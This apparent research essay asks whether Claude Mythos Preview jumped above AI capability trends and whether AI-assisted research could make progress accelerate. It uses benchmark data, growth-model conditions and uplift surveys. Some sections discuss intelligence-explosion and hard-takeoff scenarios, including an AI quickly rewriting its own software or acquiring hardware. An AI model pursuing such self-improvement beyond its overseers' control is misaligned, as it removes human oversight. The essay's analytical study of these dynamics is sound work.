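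A one-time jump in level would produce much the same range of ratios. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits one line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. If the earlier models lay exactly on the line, a 5.8-point jump would more than double the slope measured over the four and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and multiply it by about 3.5 over the two months from Opus 4.6. The ratio depends on how long before Mythos Preview the breakpoint is set, and it can't distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace.

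Even the size of the jump is uncertain. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at this level, so the error bars on Mythos Preview are large, and Anthropic says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, and also repeated the analysis as it would have looked at each earlier release. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably.

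At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. It is also equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute at Ho and colleagues' average return, or a four- to ninefold increase across their range of estimates. The compute comparison assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is about the same size as a point on Epoch AI's.

### The stated cause and the larger-model explanation

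Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. These interviews are the most direct evidence of what caused the gains, but they are also the hardest to check. Anthropic keeps the details confidential, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a method that a person had specified.

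Anthropic also points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI came from earlier, weaker models. Mythos Preview's own contribution to research can only show up in its successors. That is correct, so the jump can't be evidence of what Mythos Preview does for research. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may already have begun to speed up the work, but most of the evidence on whether they did has to come from Anthropic's interviews.

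Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the same line, which is within the error bars. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as confirmation that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its greater size. If a new way of working had sped up all of Anthropic's research, both models should have benefited, whereas greater size would help only the larger model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly suggested that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining.

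The price is consistent with this, since Mythos Preview costs four to five times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But prices also reflect demand and profit margins, and Anthropic could have used a discovery in one model before the other. Human research and greater size are also compatible explanations, because a new method may have made the larger model worth training. If size accounts for most of the jump, though, Anthropic reached a capability a few months early by sharply increasing an outside input. It could not repeat that every few months without multiplying its compute each time.

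### Comparison with other laboratories

A laboratory can jump above its own trend by catching up with its competitors. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised this objection. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, and the jump looked less impressive there. At least one score on his chart, that of Claude 3 Opus, does not match the public figure, so his exact result is doubtful.

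*How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, made the comparison more carefully. Using the Epoch AI benchmarks for which Anthropic had reported results, it estimated an ECI of 160.35 for Mythos Preview, about a month ahead of the trend across all laboratories. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding several others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. Converting Anthropic's own index directly gave 161. The ranges around these estimates run from about a month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead.

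The benchmark it replaced, SWE-bench Verified, shows how a single test can exaggerate a jump. OpenAI had audited part of it and found faulty problems amounting to 16.4% of the total, many of which reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. Its score put it ten months ahead of trend on this test alone. Memorised solutions are a likely reason, though Anthropic says memorisation was not the main cause of the model's gains.

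Epoch AI's scores support the view that Anthropic was catching up. Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the cross-laboratory trend when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below. Mythos Preview scored 160.35 to 161.5, which was 1 to 2 points above the trend. Most of its rise above Anthropic's own trend therefore brought Anthropic back to the cross-laboratory trend.

Mowshowitz argues that comparing Claude models with one another is the right comparison. He is right if the question is whether Anthropic's own research sped up, since a secret discovery or a better research assistant would help its owner first. But the comparison does not show that AI progress as a whole accelerated, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, about two weeks later.

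### Conflicting estimates for cybersecurity

Mythos Preview became known mainly for its ability to attack software, but estimates of how far ahead of trend it was in cybersecurity vary widely. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cybersecurity tests and put the model 0.75 months ahead, with 2.6 months as the optimistic end of the range. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 1.4 months ahead in the earlier analysis and about 3 in the later one.

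The conflict arises partly because the tests used different versions of the model. Some of the early tests used an internal checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. When the May analysis appeared, no model had succeeded on Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the April version later succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Several of the early benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so two models of very different ability could get similar scores.

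The June estimate is therefore the better one, but it applies mainly to writing programs that exploit known weaknesses. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding weaknesses. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, so much of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, a heavily audited software library, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

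### Progress since April 2026

If the jump had brought knowledge that sped up further research, growth should have been faster afterwards with the same inputs. The table compares the frontier with the trend that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026. The scores come from Epoch AI's September data, with two exceptions. The range for Mythos Preview comes from the May analysis, and the score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

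| Model | Date | ECI | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (estimates) | 7 April 2026 | 160.4 to 161.5 | 159.5 | +0.8 to +2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
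| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | +1.7 |

Astra was 1.7 points, or about six weeks, ahead of trend, well inside the 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. The growth rate since the spring depends on which model one starts from. It was 14.5 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro to Astra, almost exactly the earlier rate, and 19 from Fable 5 to Astra. The higher rate would be a clear acceleration if it lasted, but it is based on two models less than three months apart.

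These figures can rule out only a large change in the rate. If the rate had doubled in April, the frontier would have reached about 171 by September, just above the prediction interval. Jones's equation with φ at 1.2 predicts a 15% increase in the rate after knowledge doubles. That would have added less than 1 point by September, and individual models deviate from the trend line by more than that. Effort has also grown, so even a confirmed acceleration would need to be corrected for larger budgets.

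The frontier is also an imperfect test, since OpenAI could not have built Astra with methods that Anthropic kept secret. Anthropic's own models are a more direct one. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, the Opus models rose by about 17 points a year from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by about 14 points a year from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 in July. If the Opus models are roughly similar in size, there is no sign that Anthropic's research sped up in the first three and a half months after Mythos Preview. However, much of the work on Opus 5 may predate Mythos Preview, so any help from Mythos Preview would show more fully in later models.

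## When AI-assisted research would make growth feed itself

Even if Claude Mythos Preview helps Anthropic build better successors, progress will keep accelerating only if that help grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. People argued about whether this could happen long before language models existed.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the original argument. Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His argument has four steps:

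1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Suppose the first such machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good's third step requires, but none reaches 120.

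The missing premise is that designers improve faster than design gets harder. The philosopher David Chalmers called one version the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the premise as an open question about returns on investment, where the investment is thinking and the return is a greater ability to think.

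### The case for a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky introduced the question with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because decaying fission products released 0.6% of the neutrons late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on k.

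He then described three possibilities for AI. If k is below 1, AI research fizzles out, perhaps because each gain in performance takes exponentially more work than the last. For example, if a million units of work improve a system by only about 14 units (the natural logarithm of a million), putting those 14 back into research changes almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, a view he attributes to Robin Hanson, AI contributes a growing share of the world's research and growth speeds up gradually. If k is far above 1, one system improves itself very quickly, which Yudkowsky calls a hard takeoff.

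Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff starts with evolution, which did not need exponentially more time for each large gain in our ancestors' intelligence. He also points out that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to make their brains larger or faster. An AI system could quickly rewrite its own software or obtain more hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory. By the time those easy gains ran out, it might be capable enough to develop new kinds of hardware. The point about brains is a good reason to expect a new feedback loop, but it gives little evidence of how strong the loop would be.

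Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to this picture in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before developers have an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, they will have and use systems that are mediocre at it, so progress would visibly accelerate before any takeoff. His argument is strongest if research ability improves smoothly, and weaker if AI systems contribute little until they acquire one missing skill, just as faster aircraft could not improve the transatlantic record until they had enough range.

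### Three factors that must multiply to more than 1

Cunningham and colleagues turn this dispute into a condition on quantities that researchers could in principle measure. They ask whether growth in AI capability would accelerate if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. Their paper's title contains the popular term "recursive self-improvement", but they decided not to use it as a technical term. Two of them explain in a note for METR that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or for research without people.

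The feedback runs from algorithmic efficiency to capability, from capability to research effort, and from research effort back to efficiency. Each link has its own factor:

- **Return to research** is the percentage growth in efficiency that each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain. In Jones's equation, it equals λ/(1−φ).
- **Response of effort to capability** (ε₁) is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. Effort here combines people, AI systems and the compute they use.
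- **Response of capability to efficiency** (ε₂) is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with training compute unchanged.

To derive the condition, suppose efficiency rises by 1%. The added knowledge changes the flow of new discoveries by φ%. Capability also rises by ε₂%, which raises research effort by ε₁ · ε₂% and the flow of discoveries by a further λ · ε₁ · ε₂%. The growth rate is that flow divided by the level of efficiency, so it rises only if the flow increases by more than 1%:

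φ + λ · ε₁ · ε₂ > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1−φ gives

λ/(1−φ) · ε₁ · ε₂ > 1

The division assumes that φ is below 1. If φ were above 1, growth would accelerate even without AI researchers. The scale used to measure capability does not affect the result, because a change of scale that doubles ε₂ also halves ε₁.

Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, so the return to research is 2. Each 1% gain in efficiency then makes research harder, and effort must rise by 0.5% to keep growth steady. Suppose also that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%. If each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort, the loop raises effort by 0.6%, more than the 0.5% needed. The product is 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, and growth accelerates. If each 1% of capability adds only 0.2%, the loop raises effort by 0.4%, the product is 0.8, and growth slows.

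The table shows how long efficiency takes to rise about a thousandfold (ten doublings), and then a thousandfold again. The starting assumption is that efficiency is tripling every year at the point when outside inputs stop growing.

| Product of the three factors | First thousandfold rise | Second thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.0 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.8 | 9.1 years | 18.2 years |

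The difference eventually becomes large but is hard to see at first. After one doubling of efficiency, growth is only about 7% faster in the first case and about 7% slower in the last.

Even when feedback falls short of the condition, it amplifies any growth in outside effort. In Jones's equation, the long-run growth rate equals the rate without feedback divided by 1 minus the product. A product of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, 0.8 makes it five times as high and 0.9 ten times. This supports Christiano's prediction if the product rises slowly. Growth takes time to reach its new long-run rate, and the delay lengthens as the product nears 1. If the product went from 0.2 to above 1 within a few months, as Yudkowsky's scenario implies, there would be little warning.

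### Why full automation is not enough

The condition concerns how research effort responds to further improvements, so reaching full automation does not guarantee that it is met. Good assumed that a machine able to do all the design work would be enough to start an explosion.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest fully automated loop. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. If doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and researchers are the only input that matters, then ε₁ · ε₂ equals 1 and whether growth feeds itself depends only on the return to research.

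Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −0.5, so the return is 0.67. Suppose also that efficiency has been tripling every year, and that full automation then multiplies research effort by ten overnight. Growth is at first ten times as fast, and efficiency rises a hundredfold in about 20 months, compared with more than four years at the old rate. This would be a historic event, but the growth would not sustain itself. By the end of the 20 months it has slowed to its rate before automation, and it continues to fall.

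A return to research of 0.67 also depends on copies working well in parallel. If a thousand AI researchers mostly duplicate one another's experiments, λ is below 1 and the return is even lower.

Full automation isn't necessary either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research in which people always have to do some of the tasks, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Growth can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that AI systems can do and the amount of work they do per unit of compute both rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, while automating more tasks without improving efficiency spreads the same chips over more work. Using recent data, Tadepalli finds that the combined requirement is about as likely to hold as not.

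He separates the two because the standard equation adds up researchers as if quantity could always replace quality. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

### Human judgement, running costs and data

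The three factors can weaken as AI improves, because one input may run short while the others become plentiful. How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one eventually limits output. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of another.

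Human judgement is likely to be in short supply if AI systems can write code and run experiments but are poor at choosing which experiments are worth running. In Tadepalli's model with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, if AI systems can do 90% of tasks and the researchers concentrate on the rest, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most 100 times what the people could produce alone. At 99% of tasks, the limit is 10,000 times. The need for human work therefore still limits research output, but that limit could be a long way off, and each newly automated task raises it.

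AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which AI systems find ways to run AI systems using less computing power, so the same chips support more AI researchers. This second loop can produce self-sustaining acceleration in growth even if the main loop is slightly too weak to do so alone.

If good training data were scarce, gains in efficiency would raise capability less. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text probably gives a one-time boost. But developers may be able to keep producing practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI systems could help design them. The shortage would also ease if better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* tentatively suggested.

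### Can research labour replace experimental compute?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. But careful thought might let them run fewer and smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each possibility would mean once an AI system can fully replace human researchers. The condition for explosive growth depends on σ between labour and compute:

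| Substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Result if λ = 1, φ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Met (1.3) |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | Not met (0.8) |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | Not met (0.3) |

Here γ is the share of research effort that depends on compute. Whether progress in a field explodes can depend on σ alone. When σ is below 1, an explosion would require φ above 1, which would already have made growth accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

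The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the laboratories should have shifted much of their spending towards compute. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year.

In the first version of the analysis, the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory uses six times as much compute per researcher. In the second version, Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Compute became cheaper per unit, but frontier models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as firms do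 when they can't replace an input. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most laboratories' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of possible frontier experiments, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. They also had to infer many of the salaries, and their headcounts included staff who did no research. Prices, model sizes and budgets all changed together over the period, so their effects would be hard to separate even with better records.

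Knowing that σ is below 1 also isn't enough to work out when the bottleneck would bind. If labour and compute are equally important at first, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2 at σ = 0.5, about 5 at 0.7 and 512 at 0.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. In an online discussion of his paper, Whitfill added that σ might change over time. If it fell below 1, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out.

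### The evidence for an explosion on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic that the feedback would be strong enough. They consider a case where AI systems can do all the work of AI research, with no additional hardware. Developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so progress would be much faster from the start.

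To find out whether it would then accelerate, they compared how fast software efficiency and the research effort behind it have grown, measuring effort by the number of researchers. In image recognition, one of the areas they examined, the compute needed to run a network of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. From several such series, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In their model, this would put the return to research above 1, which leads to an explosion.

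That comparison depends on what counts as research effort, because compute for experiments grew too. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and experimental compute quadruples. Counting only researchers gives a return of about 1.6. If researchers and compute each account for half of research effort (σ = 1), the return is about 1.06. With hardware fixed, better AI can increase only the researchers' half, so the return must be multiplied by one half, which gives about 0.53. The same history therefore implies an explosion if only researchers are counted, but a fizzle if compute is counted too and hardware stays fixed.

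Eth and Davidson see two major obstacles, the shortage of compute for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of models. They argue that more efficient algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need in the past, so both could keep getting faster on the same chips.

The workaround for experiments works best if small experiments are informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because it improves the frontier model and the experimental models equally. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like that wouldn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones.

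Developers can also shorten training if they accept a smaller increase in effective compute. If efficiency rose fourfold, a developer with the same chips could train a model with four times the effective compute in the same number of months, or with twice the effective compute in half the time. Training time would therefore slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

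Training compute could be a harder limit. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run, so a discovery may help little until developers have enough compute to use it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key question in the debate about an explosion is whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

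Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is capability, A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. The response of capability to efficiency has fallen from 1 to 0, so the feedback loop is broken however good the AI researchers are.

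If training compute later rises from 10 to 100, capability jumps from 100 to 10,000. Compute accounts for a factor of ten, and the other factor of ten comes from algorithms that were already known. Measuring algorithmic progress as capability divided by compute would therefore show a tenfold gain in a period when nobody discovered a new algorithm.

Real research might not get stuck like this. Developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of what they had. The NanoGPT speedrun shows that people can find such methods, but it doesn't show that these methods could replace the much larger gains that came with scale.

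Each of these bottlenecks is plausible, but the METR note finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Growth spurts

Acceleration may also be real but temporary. AI systems will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training requires two processes whose compute costs add together:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

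A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, and AI systems can improve only A₂.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency (A) | Total gain | Effect on A of the next 1% gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1× | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.33× | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.82× | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.98× | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 2.00× | 0.001% |

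A hundredfold improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by only about 1.98 times. Each process used half of the compute at the start, so even cutting the second's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. If the second process had instead used 90% of the compute, the limit would have been tenfold. The maximum size of a growth spurt therefore depends on how much of the total compute goes to processes that AI systems can improve.

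Natural ceilings have the same effect. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code using 50% of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and least where checking requires training a large model with a new design.

On a chart, a growth spurt would at first look like a lasting slope change. The growth rate would rise, and the three-factor condition might hold for a while. Telling the two apart requires knowing which parts of the process are improving and how much of the total cost they still account for. Once it had stalled, the spurt could resume if AI systems learned to improve the part that had been limiting growth.

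### The loop through revenue and investment

Better AI systems bring in money that developers can spend on more chips and data, so the amount of compute is not really fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one research field helps others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as task automation advanced fast enough.

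Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the separate loops add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.6. Suppose also that a 1% gain in capability raises a company's budget by 0.25%, that its stocks of training compute and data eventually grow in proportion to its budget, and that capability rises in proportion to those stocks. This second loop has a strength of 0.25. If extra chips for experiments and AI researchers add another 0.2, the total is 1.05. Because the total exceeds 1, growth accelerates, even though no single loop could have sustained it.

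This kind of acceleration would probably be slower than one driven by software, because customers have to pay for the better system and suppliers have to build the chips, data centres and power supply. It would resemble the Chicago reactor, where the late neutrons were needed to take k above 1 but also kept the growth slow.

The economic loop makes it hard to separate compounding from growing budgets. If better models led investors and customers to spend more, then earlier AI progress caused some of the past growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies. They also note that much of the money comes from investors' expectations rather than current revenue. This makes the loop's strength hard to measure, since expectations can collapse while models are still improving.

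### Narrow and broad acceleration

Faster AI research might not speed up the rest of the economy. The software loop requires only that AI systems be good at improving algorithms, but their effect on the economy depends on whether they can do many kinds of work. That may require data or experience that better algorithms can't supply.

Suppose feedback from narrow capability raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.1% for each 1% gain in efficiency. If broad capability's response to efficiency stayed constant, its growth would accelerate too. But if each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens that response by 0.3%, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.2% with each such gain. Laboratories would discover better algorithms faster and faster, while their systems improved more and more slowly at most other work.

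Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics and much of programming, because work in those fields is also easy to check, and it could have large effects there. It could broaden later if, for example, a system built to optimise benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples. Other abilities that had been held back by a lack of data would then need much less of it.

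## How strong the feedback has been so far

Cunningham and colleagues applied rough estimates to their three-factor condition in September 2026. They concluded that feedback is probably still too weak for AI progress to accelerate without growth in outside inputs, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They took both rates to be threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they fitted a line to the ECI scores and training compute of many models. Its slope was 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. They treated better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, so the response to efficiency is also 6.5.

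Nobody has measured the third factor, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculated how large it would have to be. One ECI point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, takes about 15% more effective compute (1/6.5 = 0.15). If better algorithms supply that increase, a return of 1 means that research effort must also rise by 15% to keep growth from slowing. Growth therefore feeds itself only if each extra point makes research more than 15% more productive.

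The estimate of how much uplift each point has brought so far compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. It assumes that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of that period and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported at the end. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors 0.56. The product would have reached 1 only if the uplift had been nearly twelvefold. The staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the 16 points are approximate.

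### Changing the inputs

The fourfold figure is for people's output, but research effort also includes the compute used in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If the uplift applies only to that third, research effort rises 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). The table shows the product of the three factors for this case and two others, with the capability response held at 6.5.

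| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Product at a return of 0.5 | Product at a return of 1 | Product at a return of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 9% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.6× | 3% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The break-even rise per point is 31% at a return of 0.5 and 8% at a return of 2. The conclusion changes only in the case that combines the highest return with the full fourfold uplift.

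Published estimates of efficiency growth allow returns across roughly this range. Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year would give a return of 2.1, and Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size fixed, would give 0.4. But a return of 2.1 is hard to reconcile with a capability response of 6.5, because tenfold efficiency growth would then add 15 points a year. That would account for the frontier's entire recent pace, leaving no contribution from growth in training compute.

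The two factors also tend to offset each other. Ho and colleagues estimated faster efficiency growth, at sixfold a year, but a weaker response to compute, at about 3.7 points per unit of log compute. These figures give a return of 1.6 and a break-even of about 17%, close to the original 15%. The fitted slope of 6.5 may be too high because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope can include gains that came from the algorithms.

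Growth in research effort is better established. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the average is near threefold regardless of how laboratories split their spending between staff and chips. The assumption of steady growth is more doubtful. If efficiency growth is speeding up, recent effort hasn't yet had its full effect, and the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth understates the return on research effort.

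An average over 16 points can also hide a rising response. If the uplift reached only 1.5-fold over the first 12 points and then climbed to fourfold over the last four, each of those last points would have raised research effort by about a quarter, well above the break-even. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising and call for repeated measurement.

They also suggest estimating it from spending. Older studies imply that improving a model by one point is equivalent to running roughly 15 to 30% more copies of the old one. If running AI researchers is a share S of research spending, each point raises research effort by S times that amount. Even at 30%, S would have to be more than half to reach the break-even. At 15%, a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers would still be just below the break-even.

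No laboratory publishes S. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have been more than 1% at the start, so it may still be small. But the response is proportional to S, so growth that fast could soon make the calibration out of date.

### More code and more output

The fourfold uplift comes from a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced on the same projects with no AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. In a post listed by 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten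 his timelines for advanced AI if the figure were true.

METR's 2025 trial shows how unreliable such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is poor evidence about Mythos Preview. It is more relevant to the calibration's starting point, but replacing "no uplift" with the measured slowdown raises the estimate only from 9% to 10% per point.

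METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR urges caution about these answers too. Unlike the trial, the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people have become better at judging their own speed.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck.

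Some of the additional work would never have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had put off such work for lack of time, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. The fixes also didn't directly make training more efficient.

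At face value, eight times as much code corresponds to about four times the reported output. If labour is a third of research effort, that amounts to 1.6 times the research effort. None of these figures measures how much faster capability has grown.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The selection favours the models because each human choice was known to be poor, so the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher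 only about 20% of the time.

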